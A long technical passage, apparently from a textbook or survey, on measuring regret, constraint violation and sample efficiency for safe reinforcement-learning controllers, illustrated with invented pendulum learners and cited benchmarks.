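There is a limit to how much return a learner can gain by breaking the constraint. Let λ* be the price of the budget, meaning the extra return that one more unit of permitted cost would buy at the safe optimum. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) contains a proof that a policy can beat the safe optimum only in rounds where it exceeds the budget, and then by at most λ* times the excess. It follows that

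strong regret ≤ weak regret + λ* × cumulative violation.

The example gives a rough value for λ*. A's last policy has a return of 76 at a cost of 3, so cutting the budget from 5 to 3 would lower the best achievable return by at most 4, or 2 per unit of budget. B's last policy has a return of 95 at a cost of 30, so raising the budget from 5 to 30 would increase the best achievable return by at least 15, or 0.6 per unit. If the learner may choose at random between policies, each further unit of budget adds no more return than the one before, so λ* lies between 0.6 and 2.

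*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB* bounds the regret that cancellation can hide by the cumulative violation divided by δ, the margin by which some policy stays inside the budget. A tighter budget shrinks δ, so cancellation can hide more regret for the same violation. A's cumulative violation was 7, so cancellation could hide at most 14, and its strong regret had to lie between 239 and 253. B's violation was 215, so cancellation could hide up to 430. A reader who has both the weak regret and the cumulative violation can therefore tell how far to trust the weak regret.

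*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses the same inequality to show that regret cannot fall far below zero unless violations are large, and then derives a limit on the violations themselves. The paper also follows good reporting practice by plotting regret and violation side by side for 32,000 steps, averaged over ten trials, with 95% confidence intervals.

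If all of a learner's policies meet the budget, its weak and strong regrets are equal, because no safe policy can beat the best safe policy. C's regret is 520 by both measures.

### Bounds without cancellation

A regret bound is useful if it is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. Most proofs of such bounds cover tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions.

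Efroni and colleagues analysed four model-based algorithms. Before each episode, two of them solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. They use the highest returns and lowest costs consistent with their data, which is the opposite of the pessimism about cost described earlier. The best safe policy therefore always remains among the candidates, but the algorithms break the constraint while their cost estimates are too low. Their strong regret and strong violation both grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

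The other two algorithms use an adjustable penalty, which takes much less computation and is closer to what practitioners use. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the weak sums for these algorithms and left the strong version as an open question.

Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient method that updates the policy and the penalty together. To damp the swings, they added two terms to the objective. One rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, and the other pulls the penalty towards zero. These terms shift the solution slightly away from the true optimum, so the method weakens them when more episodes are planned. The bound on both strong sums is of order N^0.93, which is barely sublinear.

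Such a bound also limits the number of badly unsafe episodes. If the cumulative violation is 100 after 1,000 episodes, at most 20 of them can have exceeded the budget by 5 or more. A bound on the weak sum does not limit the number of such episodes.

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, October 2024) gives an efficient method that reaches the square-root rate for both strong sums. Its penalty is zero when the current policy appears to meet the budget and (L + 1)/ρ when it doesn't, where L is the episode length and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay inside the budget. If some pendulum policy never speeds, ρ is 5 and the penalty is 101/5, or about 20 for each step over the limit. However, the user has to supply ρ, even though it depends on a system the learner does not yet know.

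Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, accept more regret in exchange for fewer violations. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the budget by a safety margin that shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. The margin shrinks no faster than the learner's errors, so after an initial period it covers them, and the cumulative violation stays constant apart from logarithmic factors. But the margin also reduces return in every episode, and summing t^(−1/6) over N episodes gives the algorithm's regret rate, which is of order N^(5/6). The constant in the violation bound can also be very large, because the proof assumes the worst possible violation in every episode of the initial period, whose length grows at least as fast as the ninth power of the episode length.

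The table shows what these rates mean in practice, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Growth of strong regret | Proved by | Regret after four times the episodes | Episodes needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^(1/2) | Efroni and colleagues; Stradi and colleagues | 2 times | 4 times as many |
| N^(5/6) | Zuo, Wang and He | 3.2 times | 64 times as many |
| N^0.93 | Müller and colleagues | 3.6 times | About 20,000 times as many |
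| N (linear) | – | 4 times | Never halves |

In their October 2026 paper on per-step constraints, Zuo and colleagues add up the excess over the limit at every step of every episode. They keep the weak sum for return, so an unsafe policy can still have negative regret. In the worst case, both sums grow with the square root of the number of episodes. The learner doesn't need a safe policy to start from, but it has to exceed the limit to find out where the limit is.

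Both rates improve on easier problems. If every action that breaks the limit does so by at least some fixed amount, the total violation grows only logarithmically, or as a power of the logarithm. The same is true of regret if the returns of safe policies do not vary by chance, as on the deterministic pendulum. The remaining difficulty is recognising unsafe actions. An action whose average cost exceeds the limit by 0.1 takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 tries to identify, and one that exceeds it by 0.01 takes 10,000. An action may also be unsafe only because it sometimes leads to a state with no safe way out. If that happens once in 50 tries, identifying the action takes 50 times as long as identifying the dead end. Zuo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence entirely.

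These bounds describe how regret and violations grow, but they don't help much in predicting totals. One term in the per-step violation bound is S²AH², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the episode length. For a pendulum on a grid of 10,000 cells, with 11 torques and 100 steps, that term alone is about 10¹³. An episode can add at most 100 to the violation, so, ignoring constants, the bound is higher than the largest possible total violation until the learner has run about 100 billion episodes.

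### Finding the best safe return

Regret needs a value for R*, and how to get it depends on the size of the system.

For small discrete problems, a linear program gives the exact answer. Let q(s, a, h) be the probability that a policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. The expected return is the sum of q times the reward, and the expected cost is the sum of q times the cost. The program is then:

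maximise Σ q(s, a, h) × r(s, a)

subject to Σ q(s, a, h) × c(s, a) ≤ d,

with further constraints to ensure that the probabilities match the starting distribution and the system's dynamics. The evaluator recovers the policy by dividing q(s, a, h) by the total for all actions in that state at that step.

The best safe policy may have to choose at random. Suppose that A's last policy (return 76, cost 3) and B's last policy (return 95, cost 30) were the only ones available. Running B's policy in 2 episodes out of 27 and A's in the rest would give an average cost of exactly 5 and an average return of 77.4. An evaluator who searched only for deterministic policies would find a best return of 76 and understate regret by 1.4 per episode.

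The program has S × A × H unknowns. That is 125 for the random test problems of Müller and colleagues and 500 for FlexDOME's, but 11 million for the pendulum grid above. For a small control system, it is easier to give a solver the true equations of motion and put a price λ on each unit of cost. The solver then works backwards from the last step to find the policy with the highest value of

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d).

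For a given multiplier, the evaluator finds the policy that maximizes return plus the multiplier times the unused budget, which is the budget minus the policy's cost. If that policy's cost is over the budget, the evaluator raises the multiplier, and if it is under, lowers it. At any multiplier of zero or more, the maximum is at least R*, the return of the best safe policy, because that policy is one of the candidates and its unused budget is never negative. For example, if a safe policy has a return of 79 and some multiplier gives a maximum of 81, R* lies between 79 and 81. The grid used for this calculation introduces error, so the evaluator should run the policy in the original simulator and refine the grid until the values settle.

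For larger systems, the reference has to be the best return achieved by any safe learner, so the constrained runs should be long and preferably use several methods and seeds. The evaluator tests each saved policy and keeps the one with the highest return among those that appear safe. Luck in the test episodes affects this choice, so the chosen policy's measured return is probably too high and its measured cost too low. Running that policy on a fresh set of episodes removes this bias.

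The reference also has to use the same starting positions as the learner. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) examines how far the distribution of those positions can change before a policy's regret exceeds a set amount, with an example in which a pendulum has to balance above water. The budget limits an average over all starting positions, so a policy can speed more from the positions where speeding helps most. If half the episodes start with the rod near the top and half with it hanging down, the best policy might never speed in the episodes that start near the top and speed for 10 steps in the others, an average of 5 steps per episode. If every episode started with the rod hanging down, the same policy would average 10 steps and would no longer be a valid reference.

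### What a weak reference does

If the evaluator's long constrained run had reached a return of only 70, A's weak regret would be 139 instead of 239, and C's would be 420 instead of 520. The difference between the learners would still be 281, because an error in the reference shifts every learner's weak regret by the same amount. But the ratio of C's regret to A's would rise from 2.2 to 3.0, so a claim that one learner has "a third of the regret" of another depends on the reference.

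Using a learner's own final return as the reference causes a worse problem, because any learner whose return levels off will then appear to have sublinear regret. Measured against its final return of 76, A's regret stops growing after the eighth episode, as if A had found the optimum. Measured against the best safe return of 80, A still loses 4 per episode, so its regret will grow linearly for as long as it keeps that policy.

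A reference that is too high makes measured regret too large. If a learner's true regret after N episodes is 50√N and the reference is too high by 1, the error adds N to the total. After 2,500 episodes, half of the measured regret is error.

Noise from random starting positions inflates the strong sum but roughly cancels out in the weak sum. Suppose that a learner already has the best safe policy, but its returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10. The strong sum counts only the shortfalls below the expected return, which average about 4 per episode, so after 100 episodes this learner has a strong regret of about 400. The definitions use the expected return R(πₙ), not the return of a single episode. Estimating each policy's return from 100 test episodes would reduce the false regret to about 0.4 per episode. If that many tests are impractical, the weak regret reported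 alongside the cumulative violation is more reliable than a strong regret that consists mostly of noise.

### A regret theorem for continuous control

Most control systems have continuous states, so the tabular theorems don't apply to them. The main theorem of Wendl and colleagues covers this case for SOOPER, their method with a prior policy as a fallback. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ, it guarantees that

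Σ (R* − R(π̄ₙ)) ≤ O(Γ^(7/2) × √N), and C(π̄ₙ) ≤ d in every episode.

Here π̄ₙ is the policy that controls the system in episode n, including any steps on which the prior policy takes over, so regret includes the return lost to those takeovers. Every π̄ₙ is safe, so no episode can have negative regret that cancels regret from other episodes.

The square root comes from the way the model uncertainty shrinks. The proof splits each episode's regret into the loss from planning with an imperfect model and the loss from pessimistic cost forecasts, which would make the prior policy sometimes interrupt even the best safe policy. Wendl and colleagues show that both parts are at most proportional to the model uncertainty the learner encounters along its path. Each visit to an uncertain state reduces the uncertainty there, so the sum of the squared uncertainties grows slowly. A standard inequality then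 gives a bound on the sum of the uncertainties themselves, with a factor of √N.

Γ is the maximum information gain, which *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) explains as the most information about the true system that a given number of observed states and actions could provide. It is small for a smooth, simple system, where a few observations reveal nearly everything, and large for an irregular one. Half a power of Γ comes from the sum of uncertainties. The other three come from the safety penalties and exploration bonuses, which must be larger when the model could be wrong in more ways.

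Γ depends on the total number of steps, which is of order N log N because episodes lengthen slowly in the proof. The proof treats each episode as endless, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, but cuts episode n off after −log(n)/log(γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, episode 10 lasts 229 steps and episode 100 lasts 458.

The O omits a constant that doesn't depend on N but may be very large. One factor in it is exp(D²/(2σ²)), where D bounds the size of the actions and σ is the spread of the prior policy's random actions. With D = 2 and σ = 0.5, this factor is about 3,000.

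The theorem has four numbered assumptions:

1. Random disturbances are Gaussian, average zero and are independent from step to step.
2. The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast.
3. The dynamics belong to the family of functions that the learner's Gaussian process can represent, with a known limit on their complexity.
4. The prior policy is safe from the start, and safe enough in the states where it may have to take over.

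The learner's error bars must also be wide enough to contain the true system everywhere, with high probability. The reference policy must stay strictly inside the budget. It must also choose its actions with some randomness, because the proof puts an upper limit on how concentrated the action distribution can be. This excludes deterministic policies, such as the best one for the pendulum, although a slightly noisy version would qualify.

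The bound is sublinear in N only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). For a common choice of smooth Gaussian process, with states and actions in a bounded range, Γ grows only as a power of log N, which is slow enough. If the range is unbounded, *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* states that Γ usually grows linearly, which makes the bound useless. None of the four assumptions bounds the states, and Gaussian disturbances can in principle push a system anywhere. The pendulum's states are bounded because its simulator caps the speed and the angle repeats after a full turn.

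### Explore first, or learn the task throughout

Some safe learners, such as the ActSafe method of As and colleagues, explore first and work on the task later. According to Wendl and colleagues, ActSafe's guarantee therefore covers only simple regret, which means the final policy will be close to the best safe one but returns during exploration can be arbitrarily poor. They add that the learner uses some of its computation and interaction on a policy unrelated to the task.

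This matters for a fourth invented learner, D, which explores safely for five episodes, with a return of 20 in each, and then commits to a safe policy with a return of 78. After ten episodes, D's simple regret is 2, which is better than A's 4, but its cumulative regret is 5 × 60 + 5 × 2 = 310, which is worse than A's 239. If both keep their final policies, A's cumulative regret grows by 4 per episode and D's by 2, so D's is lower from the 46th episode onwards.

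Simple regret is the right measure if the practice episodes produce nothing of value, as in a laboratory. Cumulative regret is right if the system has to do useful work while it learns, as a heating controller in an occupied building does. In that case, the comparison should cover the controller's period of use, because different learners do best over ten episodes and over 100.

A guarantee on cumulative regret implies only a limited amount about the policy at the end of learning. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) study a learner that trains on many simulated tasks and then adapts to a new one, using only safe policies on the new task. They note that if the learner's regret is sublinear, a mixture of its policies, which draws one past policy at random and follows it for the whole episode, converges to the optimum. For A,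 this mixture has an expected return of 56.1, far below the 76 of its last policy. Cumulative regret alone gives only the average gap of 23.9, so an evaluation should measure the final controller's simple regret separately.

### Testing a growth rate in simulation

If regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, four times the episodes should double it. The exponent between any two run lengths is

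log(regret after 4N episodes / regret after N episodes) / log 4,

which is 0.5 for a doubling and 1 for linear growth. Some algorithms choose their settings from the planned number of episodes, as that of Müller and colleagues does. A theorem about such an algorithm concerns a separate run for each length, so reading the regret at episodes 100 and 400 of one long run doesn't test it.

Measuring regret at two run lengths is not enough to show how it grows. Suppose one learner's regret is 30√N and another's is 200 + N, as would result from large early losses followed by a permanent loss of 1 per episode. Both have a regret of 300 after 100 episodes and 600 after 400. They don't separate clearly until 1,600 episodes, when their regrets are 1,200 and 1,800.

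Müller and colleagues compared their method with the earlier version without damping, on a random problem with conflicting reward and constraint. The older method had lower weak regret, and its strong regret could be mistaken for sublinear during the experiment. But plots of individual episodes showed that its policies were still moving in and out of the safe region, so its strong regret was bound to grow linearly. Plotting each episode's loss and excess cost is therefore a good check on any fitted exponent.

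The theorems give only upper limits, so they predict less than a doubling test suggests. An exponent below 0.5 is consistent with a square-root bound, and an exponent above 0.5 over a short range doesn't refute one, because constants and logarithms may still dominate. SOOPER's bound is an extreme case. On the pendulum, the model has three inputs (angle, speed and torque), so with the smooth Gaussian process mentioned above, Γ grows at most as the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of steps, and Γ^(7/2) as the 14th power. Between 100 and 400 episodes, the bound rises by a factor of about 56, not 2. If the loss per episode is limited, a learner's regret is unlikely to grow nearly that much, so a test at this scale could hardly fail.

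Published experiments often depart from the theory they accompany. The tests of FlexDOME used a safety margin 100,000 times smaller than the theorem's, because the full margin would have been too conservative. The cumulative violation stayed nearly flat over five runs, which is good evidence that the algorithm works with the small margin, but the proof doesn't cover it. Müller and colleagues chose their settings by experiment after finding that the theoretical ones needed many more episodes to show a benefit. Wendl and colleagues plot the average regret per episode on a cart-pole task, using an ensemble of neural networks in place of the model in the theorem.

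A matching exponent would not verify the assumptions even if the experiment used the theorem's exact settings. Almost any learner that improves quickly and then slowly has a regret curve that looks like a square root over some range, even if its error bars are wrong or its prior policy is unsafe.

In a simulator the true dynamics are known, so the evaluator can check the assumptions directly. To check the error bars, the evaluator can take states and actions from the learner's runs, compute the true next state for each, and count how often it falls outside the predicted range. The theorem needs the range to hold everywhere, so a single miss shows that the condition failed in that run, but finding no misses shows only that the range held at the points tested. The evaluator can also deliberately violate an assumption, for instance by narrowing the error bars to a tenth of their width, and repeat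 the run. If the exponent stays near 0.5, then the original exponent was not evidence that the error bars were right.

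## Measuring how fast the learner improves

Cumulative regret measures the return that a learner loses while it learns. For someone who has to book time on a machine, it is more practical to know how many steps the learner needs to produce a good controller. The learning curve shows this by plotting the policy's return against the number of environment steps taken.

### Three ways to summarise a learning curve

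One summary is the number of steps to a set return:

T = min{t : R(t) ≥ R_target},

where R(t) is the return measured after t steps. Another is the return at a fixed budget of steps. The third is the area under the curve, which is the average return over the whole of training, usually divided by some reference return to make different tasks comparable.

The table applies all three to the pendulum learners, with a target of 60, or 75% of the best safe return.

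| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to a return of 60 | 500 | 300 | More than 1,000 |
| Cost incurred on the way | 21 | 55 | 40 in 1,000 steps |
| Return at 500 steps | 60 | 90 | 26 |
| Return at 1,000 steps | 76 | 95 | 46 |
| Mean return over ten episodes | 56.1 | 80 | 28 |
| Normalised area (mean return / 76) | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.37 |

The step counts include the episode in which the learner first reaches 60. Counting only the data collected before that episode would give 400 for A and 200 for B, so a study has to state which convention it uses. It should also count steps rather than episodes if episodes vary in length. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a learner that spends 10,000 steps on its first episode and so starts the second with far more experience than one that finished its first episode in a few hundred.

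In *COCO*, a guide to comparing optimisation algorithms, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue for fixing the target rather than the budget. It is clear what it means for A to need at most half as many steps as C, but not what it means for A's return at 1,000 steps to be 1.65 times C's, because that ratio depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Adding 1 to the reward at every step would leave the best policies unchanged but raise every return by 100, which would reduce the ratio to 1.2. The target would also rise by 100, to 160, and the number of steps needed to reach it would stay the same.

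However, the ranking can depend on the choice of target. Learner D, which explores safely for five episodes and then runs a policy with a return of 78, takes 600 steps to reach a return of 60, longer than A. With a target of 70, D still needs 600 steps but A needs 700. Averaging over several targets makes the result less sensitive to any one of them. *RL-IF* (2026) averages over targets at 90%, 95% and 100% performance.

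A safe policy must also be able to reach the target. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the target at 99% of the best performance by any method in the comparison. That is reasonable for learners without constraints, but on the pendulum, B's performance would raise the target to 94, and no safe policy can have an expected return above 80.

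A fixed budget of steps has a similar weakness. At 500 steps, D's return is 20 and A's is 60, but at 600 steps D's is 78 and A's is 65. In *SGPC* (2026), a comparison of safe learners, two of the competing methods were still improving on several tasks when the budget ran out. The results show which method is better at that budget, but not which would be better with more steps. To address this in video-game benchmarks, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed reporting the average return of the last few episodes at several points during training.

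### The area under the curve

Tomilin and colleagues call their version of the area reward efficiency. For a policy π trained from step T₀ to step T₁, it is

RewEff(π) = 1 / (R̂* × (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ R̂(t) dt,

where the integral covers the whole of training and R̂(t) is the measured episode return after t steps. The normaliser, R̂*, is the highest final return of any compared method on the task, with "final" meaning the average over the last 10% of the curve. Since the pendulum's episodes all have the same length, the integral reduces to the mean over episodes. A has the best final return of the two constrained learners, 76, so A scores 56.1/76 = 0.74 and C scores 28/76 = 0.37.

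Tomilin and colleagues leave the unconstrained learner out of the normaliser because its return can be far higher than any safe policy can achieve. Including B would raise the normaliser to 95 and lower the scores to 0.59 for A and 0.29 for C. The effect would be larger on the easiest version of Humanoid Velocity, where unconstrained PPO finished with a return of 5,376 and a cost of 1,153, against a budget of 25. The best of the four constrained methods in the efficiency comparison finished with a return of 2,443. With PPO in the normaliser, a method that reached 2,443 immediately and stayed there would score only 0.45. B scores 1.05 because it is left out of the normaliser and its average return during learning was higher than A's final return. B achieved that return by ignoring the speed limit.

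Because the normaliser comes from the compared methods, Tomilin and colleagues describe the result as a relative score within that set. Adding a method with a higher final return than the rest lowers the other methods' scores. This doesn't change their order on a single task, but it can reverse their order when scores are averaged over several tasks. Suppose methods X and Y score 0.8 and 0.4 on one task and 0.2 and 0.5 on another, so X leads on average by 0.50 to 0.45. If adding a third method doubles the best final return on the first task, the scores of X and Y there fall to 0.4 and 0.2, and Y leads on average by 0.35 to 0.30.

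Tomilin and colleagues also write that the best method on each task is "pinned near 1 by construction". This is true of the method's final return, but the area under its learning curve can be much lower if it starts slowly, as A does.

Excluding the unconstrained learner doesn't guarantee a safe normaliser either. On the easiest version of Point Circle, P3O had the highest final return of the four methods, 96.7, but its cost of 29.0 was over the budget. It would be better to take the normaliser only from methods that finish within the budget, or to use the best safe return where the evaluator can calculate it. With 80 as the normaliser, A scores 0.70 and C scores 0.35. These are the same numbers as in the regret calculation, since

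area / R* = 1 − (weak cumulative regret) / (N × R*),

which for A is 1 − 239/800. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also points out the connection between normalised area and cumulative regret. So on a single task, reporting both adds little, and the area has the same blind spot as weak regret: B scores a perfect 1.

The formula fails altogether if returns are negative, as they are in Gymnasium's *Pendulum*. Suppose the best final return is −150. A learner that averages −600 scores 4, and a worse one that averages −900 scores 6. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the return of a random policy, R_min, from both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

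(R(t) − R_min) / (R* − R_min).

If a random policy gets −1,200, the two learners now score 0.57 and 0.29, which ranks them correctly. The paper's version also replaces negative values with zero before averaging. This keeps a bad start from dominating the score but hides periods when the learner was worse than random.

An average over training also doesn't show the shape of the curve. If A's ten returns came in reverse order, from 76 down to 20, the mean would still be 56.1. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests averaging over one phase of training at a time, such as the last 10% to find the level at which the learner settles. It also recommends publishing the curves of individual runs.

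### Runs that never reach the target

C did not reach 60 in 1,000 steps, so its result should be recorded as "more than 1,000", which still supports the claim that A was at least twice as fast. In *ACDC* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, one method reached the target success rate on the hardest task after 75 epochs, and none of its competitors reached it. The length of the competitors' runs sets a lower limit on the speed-up, but the exact ratio is unknown.

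Measuring how fast a learner improves is harder when some of its runs succeed and others fail. For example, if five runs have a limit of 1,000 steps, three might reach the target after 400, 500 and 600 steps while two never do. The successful runs average 500 steps, but reporting only that average would wrongly suggest that the learner always reaches the target. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Reinforcement Learning in Latent Observation Spaces* (2024) drops failures in this way, reporting metrics for five of every eight agents after discarding outliers that usually showed no visible learning trend.

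One way to keep failed runs in the calculation is to assign them a time of infinity, as Bista (2026) does in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The mean is then infinite too, but the median of 400, 500, 600, ∞ and ∞ is 600. The median stays finite as long as more than half the runs succeed, and it should be reported with the success rate, which is three in five here.

Hansen and colleagues use an average that charges the failed runs to the successful ones:

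average steps per success = (steps taken in all runs, up to the target or the end) / (number of successful runs).

For the five runs this is 3,500/3, or about 1,170 steps, which estimates how long it would take to get one good controller by starting again after every failure. The same division works for cost. If each successful run incurred a cost of 20 on the way to the target and each failed run 60, the cost per good controller is 180/3 = 60, three times the average for the successful runs alone.

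This average depends on the evaluator's step limit. If the limit were 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 and the same two runs still failed, the average would rise to about 1,830. Hansen and colleagues warn that it is probably too pessimistic when the limit exists only for the benchmark and fewer than half the runs succeed. They also warn against concluding much from a few successes, since 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly better than none in 15 at the 5% level.

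A plot of the fraction of runs that have reached the target by each step keeps the most information, as long as the denominator includes the runs that never reach it. For the five runs, the curve rises to 0.2 at 400 steps, 0.4 at 500 and 0.6 at 600, and then stays there.

Runs that stop early for unrelated reasons, such as a computer fault, need different treatment. Suppose that one of the two unsuccessful runs stopped at 450 steps because of a fault. Counting it as a failure would be unfair, but dropping it would discard the fact that it had not succeeded by 450. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to logic-solving programs that were stopped early, includes the run until the step at which it stopped. At each success, the estimator multiplies the estimated fraction of unsuccessful runs by 1 − (successes at that step) / (runs still going and not yet successful).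 This gives 4/5 at 400 steps, 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53 at 500 and 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 at 600, so an estimated 73% of runs would have succeeded by 600 steps. The method is valid only if the stopping had nothing to do with how well the run was going, so it would give the wrong answer if a researcher had stopped the run because it looked hopeless.

### Speed to a safe policy

B reaches 60 first, but its policy at that point has a cost of 25, five times the budget. Bista therefore recommends building safety into the target. Safe sample efficiency is the number of steps until the policy meets both the return target and the budget, and keeps doing so:

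T_safe = min{t : R(s) ≥ R_target and C(s) ≤ d at every evaluation s from t onwards},

where C(s) is the policy's expected episode cost after s steps. A meets both conditions from its fifth episode to its tenth, so its figure is 500 steps. B never meets the budget, so its figure is "more than 1,000", the same as C's. On return alone the order is B, A, C, but only A has produced a usable controller.

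The ranking can also reverse between two constrained learners. D's safe sample efficiency is 600 steps, slightly worse than A's. If A's accident had come in the seventh episode instead of the third, A would still have reached a return of 60 after 500 steps. But it would not have been reliably safe until its eighth episode, after 800 steps, so D would have been the faster learner.

Because a run has to end, the evaluator needs a practical rule for deciding whether a learner "keeps doing so". A learner that passes only its last evaluation satisfies the formula, but that single result may be luck. Bista asks for a set number of consecutive passes, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests three for return, though it notes that the number has no theoretical basis. If a learner passes only the last one or two evaluations, the evaluator should treat the run as unfinished.

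Noise causes the opposite problem for learners designed to use the whole budget. If a policy's true cost is exactly 25 and the measurement error is symmetric, each evaluation has an even chance of coming out above 25, and the chance of passing ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000. On the easiest version of CRAX's Point Goal task, PPOLag and PPOPID both finished with a cost of 24.9, FOCOPS with 25.1 and P3O with 25.2. Under a strict cut-off, the first two would count as having found a safe policy and the other two as never having found one, although the difference has no practical importance. The evaluator can allow a small tolerance, fixed in advance and equal for all methods, or give the learners a tighter budget than the one used to judge them.

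Liu and colleagues use a stricter rule that ranks methods by lowest episode cost and uses return only to break ties. This puts safety first, but a robot that never moved would rank above any that incurred a cost while doing its task. Setting a cost budget and a return target avoids this.

Safe sample efficiency doesn't count the violations that occur before the learner reaches the target return, so it should be reported with the cost incurred up to that point. C never exceeds the budget in any episode, but if it continued to gain 4 in return per episode, it would reach 60 only in its 14th, with a total cost of 56. That is more than A's 21 and slightly more than B's 55. If every fast step wears the motor, a cautious learner that improves slowly can do as much damage before it becomes useful as a reckless one that improves quickly.

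The area can also account for safety. *SB-TRPO* (2025) averages return over episodes but counts the return as zero in any episode with a violation. With a budget of 5 instead of zero for the pendulum, this rule sets the return to zero in A's third episode and in all of B's. The scores become 0.69 for A, 0.37 for C and 0 for B.

CRAX reports reward efficiency and cumulative violation side by side, which shows why neither is enough alone. P3O had the highest mean efficiency over the eight easiest tasks, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID, and it learned faster than both on five of the eight. But it also had the most training violation on nearly every task. FOCOPS was the most efficient on three tasks (Reacher Reach, Point Goal and Point Push) but barely learned on three others.

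P3O may have learned faster partly because it violated the constraints more, but comparing four methods that differ in many ways can't establish this. More violations also didn't always lead to a higher return. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O's final return was 1,626, well below the 2,443 of PPOLag and the 2,416 of PPOPID.

### Steps, updates and computing time

All of these measures count environment steps, because steps wear out a machine and risk an accident. Offline data belong in a separate total, as described earlier. A learner can reduce the number of steps it needs by computing more between them, so its sample efficiency is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing it did.

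A gradient update is one adjustment of a neural network's parameters, based on a batch of recorded steps. Plotting return against updates instead of environment steps can be very misleading when methods collect different amounts of data per update. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) compares a method that collects one new episode per update with versions of another that collect between 10 and 5,000. On a plot against updates, the 5,000-episode version would have 5,000 times as much data as the first method at every point. The paper therefore includes a second comparison in which every method gets 50,000 episodes.

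The difference between those two methods is a common one. An on-policy learner, such as PPO, updates its policy with data from the current policy and then discards them. An off-policy learner, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), stores old data and reuses them. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO and SAC, each with and without an adjustable penalty on cost, on four CRAX tasks. Every method got 500 million environment steps. They also fixed SAC's replay ratio, the average number of times it uses each recorded step:

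replay ratio = (updates per round × batch size) / steps collected per round = (32 × 1,024) / 2,048 = 16.

Counting only the updates would have been misleading, because SAC makes just one update for every 64 environment steps but uses 1,024 recorded steps in each.

Neither family was clearly better in final return and cost. On Reacher Reach, however, SAC processed 206,000 steps per second and PPO 621,000, so a full run took 41 minutes with SAC and 13 with PPO. The comparison provides little evidence about which family needs fewer steps, because it covers only policies trained for 500 million steps, by which point an early lead may have disappeared. The two methods also took the same number of environment steps but did not reuse them equally, because PPO made six passes over each batch.

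The amount of reuse is a setting, so one method can have many different sample efficiencies. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that the number of environment steps needed to reach a given return follows

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α,

where σ is the number of updates per environment step, D_min is the number of steps needed however much the learner computes, and α and β are constants fitted to the task. Suppose that D_min is 1,000, β is 4,000 and α is 1. With one update per step, the learner needs 5,000 steps and 5,000 updates. With four, it needs 2,000 steps and 8,000 updates, and with 16, it needs 1,250 steps and 20,000 updates. Each further saving in steps costs more computing than the one before. Comparing one method at σ = 16 with another at σ = 1 would mostly measure this setting. The curve also assumes that the user adjusts the batch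 size and learning rate to suit σ. Without that, more updates can make performance worse.

Model-based learners can also replace real steps with computation by generating steps with the model. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021), for example, reports a 10- to 20-fold reduction in steps, but counts only real ones. With the settings Liu and colleagues use for the Point robot, the planner tries 500 action sequences in each of up to eight rounds and predicts eight steps of each sequence with each of four networks. This adds up to as many as 128,000 predicted steps for every real one.

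Planning with a learned model adds computing time. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports run times for a million steps on HalfCheetah with the same hardware. MR.Q, a model-free method, took 10 hours, while TD-MPC2 and MRS.Q, which plan with a learned model, took 45 and 53 hours. MRS.Q's final return was 13% higher than MR.Q's after the same number of steps, but its run took more than five times as long. TD-MPC2's return was lower than MR.Q's. In other cases, a learner that needs fewer steps also trains faster, but by a smaller factor. On a simulated drone task in *Safe Score Matching* (2026), a new safe learner needed a quarter to a sixth of the steps of two competitors, but the faster competitor took only 2.5 times as long to train.

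*FlashSAC* (2026) measures the time spent running the environment separately from the time spent on the algorithm. This split is useful because only the first part changes when the learner moves to another simulator or to a physical machine:

total time = steps × (environment time per step + computing time per step).

Suppose a model-based learner needs 10,000 steps with 0.5 seconds of computing per step, and a model-free learner needs 100,000 steps with 0.005 seconds per step. In a simulator that runs almost instantly, the model-based learner takes 5,000 seconds and the model-free one takes 500. On a machine that adds 0.1 seconds to each step, the totals are 6,000 and 10,500 seconds, so the model-based learner finishes first. The two learners take the same total time when the machine adds 0.05 seconds per step.

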